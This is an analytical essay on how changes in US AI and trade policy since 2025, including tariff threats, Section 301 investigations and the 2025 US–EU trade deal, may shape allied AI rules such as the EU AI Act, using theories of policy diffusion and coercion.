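# How changes in US policy reach the AI rules of allied countries

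## American AI policy since 2025 and the allied rules it can affect

Since January 2025, the United States has changed its AI policy more than once, and allied governments have changed their own digital rules. Observers disagree about how much the allied changes result from American pressure and how much from causes both sides share, such as the fear of falling behind economically.

Events in the summer of 2026 make it hard to tell whether American pressure changes European AI policy. In July the European Union amended the AI Act, its 2024 law on AI, and postponed the high-risk rules, which cover AI used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing. On 2 August it began to enforce the rules for developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models existing at a given time. In a February 2025 memorandum, the White House's *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion*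 (2025), President Trump had treated foreign taxes, fines and regulations on American technology companies as a single grievance and threatened tariffs in response, without distinguishing between the two sets of AI rules. American pressure could explain the postponement, but then the EU should also have spared the frontier developers, most of which are American. If the pressure had no effect, the postponement needs another explanation.

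### What changed in Washington

The first changes were domestic. On 20 January 2025, the day he took office, Trump revoked the executive order on AI that President Biden had signed in October 2023, as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) confirms. According to The Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order*, Biden's order provided for developers to share information about model safety with the government and told agencies to study the risks of AI. On 23 January, in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), Trump made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He also ordered a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's order, with instructions to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy, and gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. Neither step included any request to foreign governments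 about AI. An ally that loosened its own rules in response would have been copying the United States or acting on worries about competition from it, not giving way to a demand.

In a memorandum on overseas extortion dated 21 February 2025, Trump promised tariffs and other measures against foreign governments that burden American companies in ways that are discriminatory, disproportionate or intended to transfer the companies' money or intellectual property abroad. He told the US Trade Representative, the official in charge of trade negotiations, to decide whether to renew investigations of several countries' digital taxes under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. Section 301 allows tariffs or other penalties after an investigation finds a foreign practice unfair. He also ordered an inquiry into whether EU or British measures push American companies to moderate content in ways that undermine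 free speech. In *Chronicle of a Tax and Digital Trade War Foretold*, the law firm Steptoe took the EU to be the principal target but warned that other countries could face tariffs too. The memorandum does not mention AI, but its complaint about foreign regulations that could "inhibit the growth or intended operation" of American companies is broad enough to cover the AI Act.

On 23 July 2025 the administration published its AI Action Plan, with more than 90 federal actions on innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. The important part for allies was its export plan. According to Katten's *White House Reveals AI Action Plan*, the Commerce and State Departments were to work with industry on "full-stack" packages for friendly countries, ranging from hardware and models to technical standards. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, saw this as a clear break with the Biden administration,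 which had relied on controlling exports of advanced chips. That approach had produced the AI Diffusion Framework in January 2025, a set of proposed worldwide rules on access to computing power. The framework angered allies, and Trump rescinded it.

The plan does address severe risks. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists biosecurity, model evaluations and interpretability (research into how models work internally) among the plan's priorities. The entry classes the plan as applying mainly to the government and not to private companies. The administration had moved away from placing duties on developers, while the EU was about to enforce such duties.

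In 2026 the US government moved partly back towards control, with restrictions on chips and models that included a June executive order on frontier models. By the autumn it was talking about guardrails while remaining hostile to strong regulation. An ally looking to follow American policy would have found a rather different line in July 2026 than in July 2025.

### How the AI Act works

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Most of it covers AI systems, meaning products put to a particular use, and its strictness depends on that use. The European Commission's *AI Act* describes four levels of risk. The highest level consists of nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping the internet. High-risk uses, the next level, are legal under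 conditions. The third level includes chatbots and deepfake generators, and its main requirement is to make clear to people that they are dealing with AI or looking at its output. All other systems face minimal rules or none.

That scheme works well enough for a CV-sorting program but poorly for a large language model, which can also write computer code and answer questions about chemistry. The Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose models that apply regardless of how a model is used. Every provider must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" have further duties. The rules apply to any provider that places a model on the EU market, and the European Commission has made clear that it does not matter where the provider is established.

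| Part of the AI Act | Start date | Highest fine for a large company | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | 2 February 2025 (ninth ban: 2 December 2026) | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | National authorities and the Commission's AI Office |
| High-risk rules | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | €15 million or 3% | Mostly national authorities |
| Transparency rules | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% | National authorities and the AI Office |
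| General-purpose model rules | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% | AI Office alone |

The start dates come from *Article 113* of the EU AI Act, as amended by the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus. As the last row shows, developers of general-purpose models had legal duties from August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate them, order corrections or impose fines until a year later, as Soares (2026) explained in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

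In each row, the higher of the two figures is the maximum fine, although the EU AI Act's *Chapter XII* gives small and medium-sized firms the lower figure for breaches of the rules on systems. For the largest companies, the percentage gives the higher figure. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation*, objected to this on behalf of American industry, using Microsoft as an example. Microsoft's revenue in the 2025 fiscal year was $281.7 billion, and its AI business was on course to bring in about $13 billion a year. Three percent of total revenue is roughly $8.5 billion, so a single maximum fine would equal about two thirds of a year's AI revenue.

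Nagrath regards this as a disadvantage for American firms in particular. A European company with the same worldwide sales would face the same ceiling, but hardly any European company sells AI on that scale, so the complaint has some force in practice. It is less convincing as a prediction of what companies will pay. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a model provider only for an intentional or negligent breach, must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its response, and must keep the fine proportionate. The EU's Court of Justice can then reduce or cancel the fine.

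### Four kinds of allied rule

Trump's memorandum grouped very different foreign measures together, as does much of the commentary. Assessing how American pressure affects AI safety requires distinguishing at least four kinds of measure.

AI safety rules are duties on developers to assess and reduce severe risks from their most capable models. In the EU these are the further duties for models with systemic risk, a category the law presumes to include any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of computing). Nagrath cites a count by the research group Epoch AI in which 12 developers have probably crossed that line, 7 of them American and only 1 European. American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore carry most of the cost. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 55* they must do the following:

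- evaluate their models, which includes adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make a model behave badly;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

The risks in question include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, and cyber offence, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The rules covering these risks address severe AI risk more directly than any other kind of allied rule, but they are not limited to it, since the same list includes harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The copyright and documentation duties that bind every general-purpose provider are even less related to severe risk, and an American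 complaint about copyright would not be a complaint about safety.

The high-risk rules address a different worry, typically that a program will unfairly reject someone's job application or loan. They bind the companies that supply such systems and the organisations that use them. American suppliers are prominent here too. Nagrath cites Palantir, whose software police forces use in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands, and an industry report on AI in European health care in which 65 percent of the 20 key companies had American headquarters. Some high-risk uses could cause large-scale damage, most obviously AI in the safety components of critical infrastructure, but most of the harm would come from decisions about individual people. A developer could comply with all these rules and still release a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, so the postponement of the rules is little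 evidence of the EU's attitude to frontier AI.

The EU's platform and competition laws predate the current argument about AI. The Digital Markets Act governs competition among large platforms, and the Digital Services Act governs how they handle online content. Both apply mainly to the biggest American companies, including Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta, though they also cover the Chinese-owned TikTok. Neither law has much to do with severe AI risk, but the Digital Services Act does cover some AI products. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Commission used the act to open an investigation of X over its AI tool Grok, after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform. The AI Omnibus also makes the risk assessment under the Digital Services Act the first step in examining any AI system embedded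 in a very large platform. A concession on platform law could therefore weaken oversight of some AI products even if the AI Act stayed the same.

Digital services taxes have no such overlap and no bearing on severe AI risk. They are national taxes on the revenue of large online firms, most of them American, and they apply regardless of what a company's models can do. In his memorandum, Trump lists the taxes of France, Austria, Italy, Spain, Turkey, the United Kingdom and Canada, and says they could cost American companies billions of dollars.

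American companies have different stakes in these rules. Google develops frontier models, runs platforms that both EU laws cover and pays digital services taxes, so it stands to gain from almost any concession. Anthropic has no search engine or marketplace and is affected mostly by the AI safety rules. An ally that wants to placate Washington therefore has some choice about what to give up. If it abandons a digital tax, American pressure has changed its digital policy but not its AI safety rules.

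### Which allies, and which channels

"Ally" here means a country that has a mutual defence treaty with the United States. It also includes the EU, which is not party to such a treaty but makes trade policy and much technology law for 27 states, 23 of them in NATO. The main cases are the EU and Britain. The comparison cases are Canada, which is also in NATO, and Japan, South Korea and Australia, which have separate defence treaties with the United States. The Gulf states are excluded because they have no comparable treaty, although they have signed large AI deals with the Trump administration.

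A channel is a route by which a change in American policy alters what an allied government decides about AI. There are six to examine:

- **Trade threats:** Washington threatens tariffs, sometimes after a Section 301 investigation, unless an ally changes a rule.
- **Trade deals:** an ally promises in writing to change or forgo a digital rule, usually in exchange for relief from tariffs.
- **Diplomacy:** American officials make speeches, lobby foreign governments and deny visas to people they associate with digital regulation.
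- **Military dependence:** an ally avoids a quarrel over technology because it relies on American forces for its defence.
- **Chips:** the United States uses export controls, which require a government licence before goods or technology go to foreigners, to set terms for access to advanced chips.
- **Frontier models:** an ally's government and companies come to rely on American models, and access to them becomes something Washington can grant or withhold.

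The rival explanation is that a shared cause moves the United States and an ally in the same direction without either influencing the other. Scott (2026) gives some reason to take this seriously, finding in *The EU and US Can’t Agree on Tech* that Brussels and Washington were gradually moving closer on AI governance and children's online safety even as trust between them had collapsed, especially after the White House tried to annex Greenland in early 2026. American and European authorities had even won similar cases against Google over its app store. US pressure seems unlikely to explain this convergence, since European officials had come out of the Greenland affair more determined to reduce their reliance on the United States. It is more plausible that both sides were reacting to the same products and companies, though similar outcomes alone cannot establish this.

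## Why one state's demand changes another state's law

Research on how policies spread between countries can help distinguish American influence from a shared cause. *The International Diffusion of Liberalism* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, 2006) defines diffusion as a process in which one country's policy decisions depend systematically on the earlier choices of others. Its null hypothesis, which researchers keep unless they find evidence against it, is that each government decides independently. Governments can still be deciding independently when they react similarly to a shared cause, such as a change in world prices.

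### Four ways a policy can spread

Simmons and colleagues distinguish four mechanisms of diffusion: coercion, competition, learning and emulation. An ally could adopt the same AI law through any of them, but a researcher would need different evidence in each case.

In coercion, a powerful country deliberately changes a weaker one's incentives, leading it to adopt a policy it would otherwise have resisted. For example, the United States might threaten tariffs unless an ally exempts American developers from safety testing. In a softer form, a large country changes its own policy so drastically that smaller ones have little choice but to adjust, as Mexico did when it liberalised its trade after the United States and Canada agreed to free trade with each other. It is debatable whether this counts as coercion, since the large country may not have intended to affect the others.

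Under competition, a government loosens a rule without anyone demanding it, because a rival has loosened its own and it fears losing investment or exports. For example, an ally might have dropped plans for compulsory model testing after Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, hoping to attract AI companies. The effect should be strongest between similar economies. In the collection that Simmons and colleagues introduce, Duane Swank finds that the rich countries that followed the American corporate tax reform of 1986 most closely had lightly coordinated market economies like the American one. Swank attributes this to competition for investment. If AI rules follow the same pattern, American deregulation should affect Britain sooner than Germany.

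Learning means that a government changes its beliefs about what works. An ally might adopt a test for biological weapons risk after seeing American evaluators use it to identify a dangerous model. Or it might decide that such tests are unnecessary after watching the United States manage without them for several years. Governments can learn the wrong lesson, and they often learn selectively. Another study in the collection found that governments cutting public employment in the 1980s and 1990s paid attention to evidence that cuts helped the economy and heavily discounted evidence that they did not.

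A government emulates when it copies a policy without much evidence of whether it works, because leading countries or its peers have adopted it and it has come to seem appropriate. A country that published a national AI action plan mainly because the United States had one would be emulating.

Researchers can tell these mechanisms apart if they have enough data. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) studied three types of antismoking policy in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000 and found evidence of all four: cities learned from earlier adopters, competed with their neighbours, imitated larger cities and responded to coercion by state governments. Imitation faded sooner than the rest. Research on AI rules has far fewer cases to work with. The comparison is also imperfect because Washington lacks the legal authority over its allies that an American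 state has over its cities, so it has to make refusal damaging to them.

### A model of the decision to concede

Suppose that Washington threatens tariffs unless an ally drops a rule. A simple model of the ally's choice needs four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that Washington carries out the threat;
- *T* is what the tariffs would cost the ally;
- *V* is the value of the rule to the ally's government;
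- *R* is the cost of inviting further demands by giving way to this one.

The government concedes if

*p* × *T* > *V* + *R*

The left side is the expected cost of holding out, and the right side is the cost of conceding. If there is a 30 percent chance of tariffs that would cost €20 billion, the expected cost of holding out is 0.3 × 20 = €6 billion. If the rule is worth €4 billion and further demands would cost €1 billion, conceding costs €5 billion, so the government concedes. If further demands would cost €3 billion, conceding costs €7 billion, so the government refuses.

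Small differences in belief can also determine whether a government gives way. It does so if it puts the chance of tariffs above 25 percent when *R* is 1, or above 35 percent when *R* is 3. Two allies could therefore face the same threat, value the rule equally and still respond differently, so one ally's refusal does not show that the threat was empty.

The chance *p* depends partly on what tariffs would cost the country imposing them. Most governments want to avoid that cost, which makes their threats doubtful. Foreign Policy's *Trump's Bad Economics of Bullying* (2025) argues that Trump's tariff threats are credible because he already favours tariffs as economic policy. But the target of such a threat may expect tariffs even if it concedes, which gives it less reason to concede. If there is still a 10 percent chance of tariffs after a concession, conceding saves (0.3 − 0.1) × 20 = €4 billion,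 and the government in the example should refuse even with *R* at 1.

In January 2026, South Korea still faced the threat of higher US tariffs despite having signed a trade deal in 2025. According to Tabatabai and Drennan (2026), in *Understanding Trump's Coercive Foreign Policy*, a senior Pentagon official praised the country as a "model ally", and the next day Trump announced an increase in its tariff rate from 15 to 25 percent because its legislature had not yet approved the deal.

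The model's biggest simplification is to treat a government as a single actor weighing gains against losses. The tariffs and the rule affect different people. One use of economic coercion, according to the IMF (2026), is to induce powerful groups abroad to press their own governments to change course. A carmaker facing a tariff knows what it stands to lose and has lobbyists. An AI safety rule lowers the chance of a disaster for the whole population, but few voters will notice that benefit. A government under pressure may therefore act as though *V* were smaller than it is. However, defying Washington can be popular. Tabatabai and Drennan credit Trump's threats against Canada with helping the Liberal Party overcome a 25-point deficit before the 2025 election. A leader who expects a similar boost has an extra reason to refuse US demands.

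The ally's choice may also involve more than one rule. Tariffs on cars as a penalty for digital regulation are an example of issue linkage, which means making the treatment of one subject depend on a concession on another. If Washington would settle for any of several concessions, the ally should offer the one with the lowest *V* + *R*. A government might refuse to give up AI safety rules if doing so would cost it €7 billion, but abandon a digital services tax if that would cost it €2 billion.

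### Why allies concede more than rivals

The best-known argument about *R* comes from *The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner 1999). The book defines economic coercion as a threat or act to disrupt economic exchange unless the target accepts a political demand, which covers tariffs as well as embargoes. A government that expects many future disputes with the country threatening it has reason to resist, because giving way would strengthen an opponent and earn the government a reputation for yielding. An ally expects fewer disputes, so it thinks mostly about the immediate costs and concedes more.

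The pain a sanction causes is a poor guide to its result, as Drezner's two opening cases show. United Nations sanctions cost Iraq about half its pre-war national product after it invaded Kuwait in 1990, but it still refused to surrender any Kuwaiti territory. In 1991 and 1992 the United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel, a close partner, to make it stop building new settlements in the occupied territories. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir refused and lost the June 1992 election, and his successor, Yitzhak Rabin, agreed to the freeze. The sanctions on Israel worked even though they were far milder. The comparison is not entirely fair, since Washington asked much less of Israel than the UN asked of Iraq, and it got its way only after a change of government.

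In Drezner's theory, a country has less to gain from weakening a friend than a rival, so it should threaten an ally only if the ally would suffer much more than the country making the threat. He predicts significant concessions in such cases. Against a rival, the same gap in harm should bring only moderate concessions, and a small gap should bring minor ones. Past threats against allies therefore succeeded partly because governments made them only when the odds were good. An administration that threatens allies routinely will make many threats with worse odds.

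It will also change what allies expect. Under Drezner's theory, an ally that comes to expect repeated conflict should start to bargain like a rival. Tabatabai and Drennan think something like this is happening. During the crisis over Greenland in January 2026, European governments publicly considered retaliatory tariffs on $108 billion of trade, and some European officials believe this united front made Trump back down. Those officials have an interest in saying so, and opposition from both parties in Congress may also have mattered.

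Drezner (2026), in *Network and Structural Power*, finds that recent American coercion through economic networks has worked best against long-standing allies, but expects diminishing returns as those allies look for ways to depend less on the United States. Drezner also argues that Washington now coerces more without gaining more, but the source for that claim is a 2019 article, which predates the threats made since 2025. Allies cannot quickly replace the American market or American technology. Their *R* may have risen a good deal since early 2025 while their *T* has hardly fallen, so it is risky to predict their behaviour in late 2026 from what they conceded in the first months of Trump's second term.

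### Power over networks

A tariff threat works because the United States is a large market. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) describe a source of power that depends less on size. Networks for moving money, information and goods tend to concentrate around a few hubs, and a state with authority over a hub can use it against others in two ways. It can collect the information that passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after a prison design in which one guard can watch every inmate. It can also cut others off from the network, which they call the chokepoint effect.

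A state can use a network hub on its territory to put pressure on other countries only if it has laws and agencies that can compel the hub's owners to cooperate. Farrell and Newman compare two networks. In the messaging system that banks use to arrange transfers, the United States and its allies together could both demand information and exclude other countries. On the internet, the United States could obtain data from the American companies at the centre, but it had no domestic institutions for ordering them to shut another country out. The leading AI chip designers and model developers are also American, but by the same reasoning this gives Washington a chokepoint only if it has the legal power to make them refuse foreign customers.

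Where that power exists, it can make *T* very large, because losing access to a network may do more damage than a tariff on exports. Drezner points out that a state can exclude one country from a network and still threaten all the others, whereas troops sent to one place cannot be in another. The United States may not even need to make a threat. A government that depends on an American network may never propose a rule that would annoy Washington, in which case researchers will find no threat or concession.

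The main danger for the state that holds the hub is overusing it. Before 2022, American, European and Russian policymakers all believed that gas pipelines gave Russia power over Europe. When Russia invaded Ukraine, Europe found other suppliers at some cost, and Russia could not redirect the gas without building new pipelines, which will take at least a decade. The more easily allies can find substitutes for American AI, the more it resembles Russian gas rather than the banks' messaging system.

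### The record of Section 301

Section 301, the law behind Washington's current threats against European digital rules, offers a long record against which to test these ideas. Elliott and Bayard (1994), in *Reciprocity and Retaliation in U.S. Trade Policy*, assessed the cases that ended between 1975 and 1993, 72 in all. Elliott and Richardson (1997), in *Determinants and Effectiveness of "Aggressively Unilateral" U.S. Trade Actions*, added 15 more and sorted the 87 outcomes into four groups:

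- 12 clear failures, with no agreement at all;
- 30 marginal failures, in which the other government signed an agreement but never carried it out or later reversed it;
- 34 partial successes, with agreement on some of the American complaints;
- 11 clear successes, with substantial agreement on all of them.

If the last two groups count as successes, Washington succeeded in 45 of 87 cases, or 52 percent, but it got nearly everything it wanted in only 13 percent. The marginal failures show that a trade deal doesn't guarantee the promised laws will pass on time. Brazil, for example, settled a dispute over intellectual property in February 1994 by promising new patent and copyright laws, and its congress then missed the deadlines for both.

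Results vary widely around this average, depending on the type of case. Elliott and Richardson separate practices that block goods at the border, such as quotas, from all others, including domestic regulation, subsidies and rules on services. They also measure how much the target country depended on the American market.

| Type of case | Successes | Cases | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 45 | 87 | 52% |
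| Border practices | 20 | 27 | 74% |
| All other practices | 25 | 60 | 42% |
| Other practices, exports to the US above 10% of the target's national product | 8 | 10 | 80% |
| Other practices, exports to the US of 3–10% | 12 | 29 | 41% |
| Other practices, exports to the US below 3% | 5 | 21 | 24% |

AI rules are domestic regulation, so the lower rows are the relevant ones. Their numbers are small, but they fit the bargaining model, in which a country that sells more to the United States has a higher *T*. They also suggest that US pressure should change Canada's rules more easily than the EU's, because Canada depends far more on the American market.

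Elliott and Richardson found no evidence that making threats public, by publishing lists of goods for retaliation, made success more likely, and they suspect that it may have stiffened resistance. They also found that countries facing an unusually large share of the complaints over three years conceded somewhat less often, as one would expect if repeated demands raise *R*, but this result could easily be due to chance.

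A success rate of about half may be a poor measure of American power, because Elliott and Richardson could not observe the governments that quietly changed a policy to avoid a complaint, or the American companies that never complained because they expected to lose. They note a parallel with lawsuits. Plaintiffs with hopeless cases tend not to sue and defendants with hopeless cases tend to settle early, so the remaining disputes divide roughly evenly however strong the law is.

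The record of actual retaliation calls for similar caution. China Daily reports an analysis by the Peterson Institute for International Economics, which published Elliott and Bayard's book, that found retaliation under Section 301 worked less than 20 percent of the time. The governments most willing to concede will usually have done so before any tariff began, leaving mostly stubborn ones to face the tariffs, so the low success rate does not prove that tariffs are useless.

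A larger study, *Constraining and supporting effects of the multilateral trading system on U.S. unilateralism* (Benavente, 2010), covers 127 cases, 117 of which are in its statistical analysis. Benavente counts a case as successful if the target removes the disputed measure or opens its market in some other way as compensation. The United States succeeded more often when it also took the dispute to the World Trade Organization (WTO) or its predecessor than when it bypassed them, and settlements were more likely in the early stages than after a ruling.

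Nearly all this evidence is old. The United States rarely used Section 301 after the WTO was created in 1995, because WTO rules generally barred members from judging trade disputes on their own (Cato Institute, 2022). Trump revived it in 2017, chiefly against China. Many of the earlier cases concerned a single product, such as beer, footwear or films, and presidents at the time did not usually regard tariffs as desirable in themselves. Both *p* and *T* are probably higher now. The differences between types of case seem more likely to hold than the overall rate.

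### Four checks for American influence

Success rates cannot settle who caused any particular change. Simmons and colleagues ask anyone who alleges coercion to identify the coercing party, show that it wanted the policy and trace the channel through which it acted. They also expect researchers of diffusion to show that domestic conditions alone cannot explain what happened. For changes in allied AI rules, these requirements translate into four checks:

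1. **Washington asked for that change.** A complaint about digital regulation in general is weak evidence about a specific article of the AI Act.
2. **The change came after the request.** The date to compare is when officials first proposed the change, since the final vote may come a year or more later.
3. **Domestic causes would not have produced it.** Local companies, a new government or missed technical deadlines might have led to the same result.
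4. **The ally also met demands that only Washington made.** If it granted only what its own industry wanted too, American pressure may have added nothing.

Foreign pressure is easiest to distinguish from a shared cause when the change in law has little domestic support. If European companies wanted the high-risk rules postponed as much as the US government did, the AI Omnibus would look the same with or without American threats. A special exemption for American developers would be much harder to explain by European politics.

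The checks can still mislead in both directions. An ally that drops a plan because it expects American anger will fail the first check, even though American power was the reason. A government may also welcome foreign pressure as an excuse for something it already wanted to do. Simmons and colleagues cite research by James Vreeland, who argues that governments often accept loans from the International Monetary Fund because they want the conditions attached. For the same reason, a minister's claim that Washington forced an unpopular retreat on AI rules is not very reliable evidence that it did.

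Pressure and domestic causes can also work together. The government in the earlier example valued its rule at €4 billion and put the cost of further demands at €3 billion. Conceding would have cost it €7 billion, so it refused to give way to a threat worth €6 billion. If its own companies then persuade it that the rule is worth only €2 billion, conceding costs €5 billion and it gives in. It would have kept the rule without the threat, because it still thinks the rule is worth having, and it would have defied the threat without the lobbying. Both were necessary, and there is no correct way to divide the responsibility between them.

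## Tariffs and trade investigations against European digital rules

Between August 2025 and October 2026, the Trump administration threatened European governments over their digital rules and taxes at least eight times. Most of the threats concerned the Digital Markets Act or digital services taxes, and none singled out the AI Act. The EU faced new American tariffs in this period, but the administration gave other reasons for them. By the end of October 2026 it had not opened a Section 301 investigation into any European digital law, although Trump had promised in July to do so immediately.

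### How a Section 301 case works

Section 301 gives most of the power to the US Trade Representative (USTR). A case has four stages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress:

1. **Opening.** A company or any other interested person can petition the USTR, who has 45 days to decide whether to investigate. The USTR can also open a case without a petition. Either way, the office must publish a notice and give the public a chance to comment.
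2. **Investigation.** The USTR has to ask the foreign government for consultations. If these fail and a trade agreement covers the dispute, the USTR must use that agreement's procedure for settling disputes. A committee of officials from several agencies holds hearings and recommends what to do.
3. **Finding.** In cases outside any trade agreement, the USTR has 12 months to decide. The USTR must act against a practice that violates a trade agreement, or that is "unjustifiable" and burdens American commerce. If the practice burdens commerce but is only "unreasonable or discriminatory", the USTR can choose whether to act.
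4. **Remedy.** The USTR can impose tariffs or other import restrictions, withdraw trade concessions, or sign a binding agreement in which the other government ends the practice or pays compensation. Tariffs lapse after four years unless someone asks for their continuation and the USTR reviews the case.

The USTR both investigates and decides the case, and the legal standard is loose. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies*, a report from a Washington technology policy think tank, explains that a practice can be unreasonable without violating any international obligation if it is otherwise unfair and inequitable. Section 301 also requires less proof of injury than other American trade laws. An administration that wanted a finding against a European digital law could probably reach one, but it would be hard to do so quickly.

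The remedy can fall on a different industry from the one that caused the complaint, so a finding about app stores could lead to tariffs on cars or cheese. 冯 (2026) interviewed the trade consultant Yan Guangpu for *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Yan thinks European exporters with no direct link to technology could suffer most from a case about digital rules. Those exporters would then have a reason to lobby against laws that hadn't affected them before.

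### Why the Supreme Court made Section 301 more important

In 2025 Trump used a faster method. He declared national emergencies and imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that no earlier president had used to impose tariffs. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorise them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026), the Court reasoned that IEEPA allows the president to "regulate" imports, but the government could not identify any federal law in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. In a part of his opinion that only two other justices joined, Chief Justice Roberts contrasted IEEPA with laws, such as Section 301, in which Congress had delegated tariff powers explicitly and within strict limits.

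The administration then began rebuilding its tariffs on a firmer legal basis. It imposed a temporary 10 percent tariff, which expired in July 2026, under another part of the Trade Act. In March it opened two Section 301 investigations, one into excess industrial capacity in 16 economies and the other into whether 60 economies keep out goods made with forced labour. The forced labour investigation led to tariffs of 10 or 12.5 percent after only about four months, and these applied to the EU, Japan and Australia, among many others. *Trump threatens EU with tariff probe over Google, tech fines* (Hallam, 2026) describes the response as a mixture of outrage and bafflement.

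Section 301 investigations can also cover digital policy and lead to tariffs, as one did for Brazil. In July 2025 the USTR (2025) opened an investigation into Brazil's practices on digital trade and electronic payments, along with ethanol, deforestation and several other subjects. The announcement referred to Brazilian attacks on American social media companies. The investigation ended in June 2026, and a 25 percent tariff with some exemptions followed in July. Because the case combined so many complaints, it is impossible to say how much of the tariff was a penalty for digital policy.

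The ruling therefore changed which threats Europeans had reason to believe. Before February 2026, Trump could announce a tariff over a digital law and impose it within weeks. After the ruling, he needed an investigation lasting from a few months to a year. The steel and aluminium tariffs were an exception because they rest on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, a national security law that the ruling did not affect. The administration could keep up the pressure on steel simply by leaving an existing tariff in place.

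### What the 2025 trade deal says about digital rules

Trump and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, reached a trade deal at Turnberry, Scotland, in July 2025. The European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025) set out the terms in writing on 21 August. The EU agreed to abolish its tariffs on American industrial goods, and the United States agreed to cap its tariffs on most European exports at 15 percent. The German Marshall Fund (2025) notes that the framework is not legally binding.

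Only one of the 19 points deals with digital barriers. Both sides commit to "address unjustified digital trade barriers" but do not specify which ones. The EU confirms that it will not adopt network usage fees, which would make large content companies pay telecoms operators for the traffic they generate. Both sides also promise not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. The statement does not mention the Digital Markets Act, the Digital Services Act or the AI Act, and it mentions AI only in a clause about buying American chips.

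The statement is much less vague about environmental law. It names the EU's rules on deforestation, its carbon border levy and two laws on corporate sustainability. One of these, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, makes large companies check their supply chains for environmental and human rights abuses. The EU promised to propose changes to its provisions on civil liability and climate transition. American negotiators could clearly get a demand about a particular law into the text, so either they didn't ask for changes to the AI Act or they failed to get them.

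The EU later narrowed its supply chain laws, but even this is an uncertain example of American influence. Euronews' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (2026) attributes the cuts to pressure from businesses and reports that Washington thought they did not go far enough. Six months before the joint statement, *Trump's tariffs* (Berg, 2025), a paper for the think tank Centre for European Reform, had proposed this sort of concession. Brussels was already simplifying its sustainability laws, so it could present the work as a deal and give Trump a "win". A government that follows this advice gives up very little, but to an outside observer it appears to have given in to an American demand.

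The two sides soon disagreed about what the deal covered. Tech Policy Press quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the EU's digital rules had never been part of the talks. According to Steptoe, the EU came to see further American demands about those rules as a violation of the truce. The administration could reply that it considered the Digital Markets Act an unjustified digital barrier and that the EU had promised to deal with such barriers.

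### From the August 2025 threat to the steel demand of October 2026

The table lists the threats and offers that followed the joint statement. The last two columns cover events up to the end of October 2026.

| Date | Threat or offer | Rule at issue | What Washington did | What the European side did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | New tariffs on countries that tax or regulate American technology firms | Digital taxes and digital regulation in general | Opened no Section 301 case against the EU | Kept its rules and continued with the trade deal |
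| September 2025 | Retaliatory tariffs over a fine on Google | EU competition law | Opened no case | Continued to fine American firms |
| November 2025 | Lower steel and aluminium tariffs in return for softer digital rules | Digital Markets Act and similar laws | Kept the steel tariff | Refused |
| December 2025 | Fees or restrictions on European service companies | No single law | Opened no case | Was discussing the Digital Markets Act with the USTR by April 2026 |
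| Mid-June 2026 | 100% tariff on French wine | France's digital services tax | Opened no case | France still had the tax in late July |
| Late June 2026 | 100% tariff on all goods from any country imposing such a tax | Digital services taxes | Opened no case | No change in EU law, since the taxes are national |
| July 2026 | Section 301 investigation and a "substantial" tariff | Fines on Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta | Opened no case | Left the laws behind the fines in place |
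| October 2026 | No relief on steel and other goods without softer enforcement | Digital Markets Act | Kept the steel tariff | The Commission passed the message on to member states |

Trump made the first threat within a week of the joint statement, in a social media post accusing other countries of using digital taxes and rules to "harm, or discriminate against, American Technology". He did not name the EU, but Euronews (2025) considered it the unmistakable target. Officials in Brussels had tended to treat his earlier threats as negotiating tactics, but this one alarmed them more because the negotiations were over. The Commission's chief spokesperson called it "extraordinary and unexpected", according to DW's *Digital taxes put US-EU trade talks under pressure*. In September, Trump threatened tariffs again after the EU fined Google $3.47 billion in an antitrust case, according to a report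 carried by LexisNexis.

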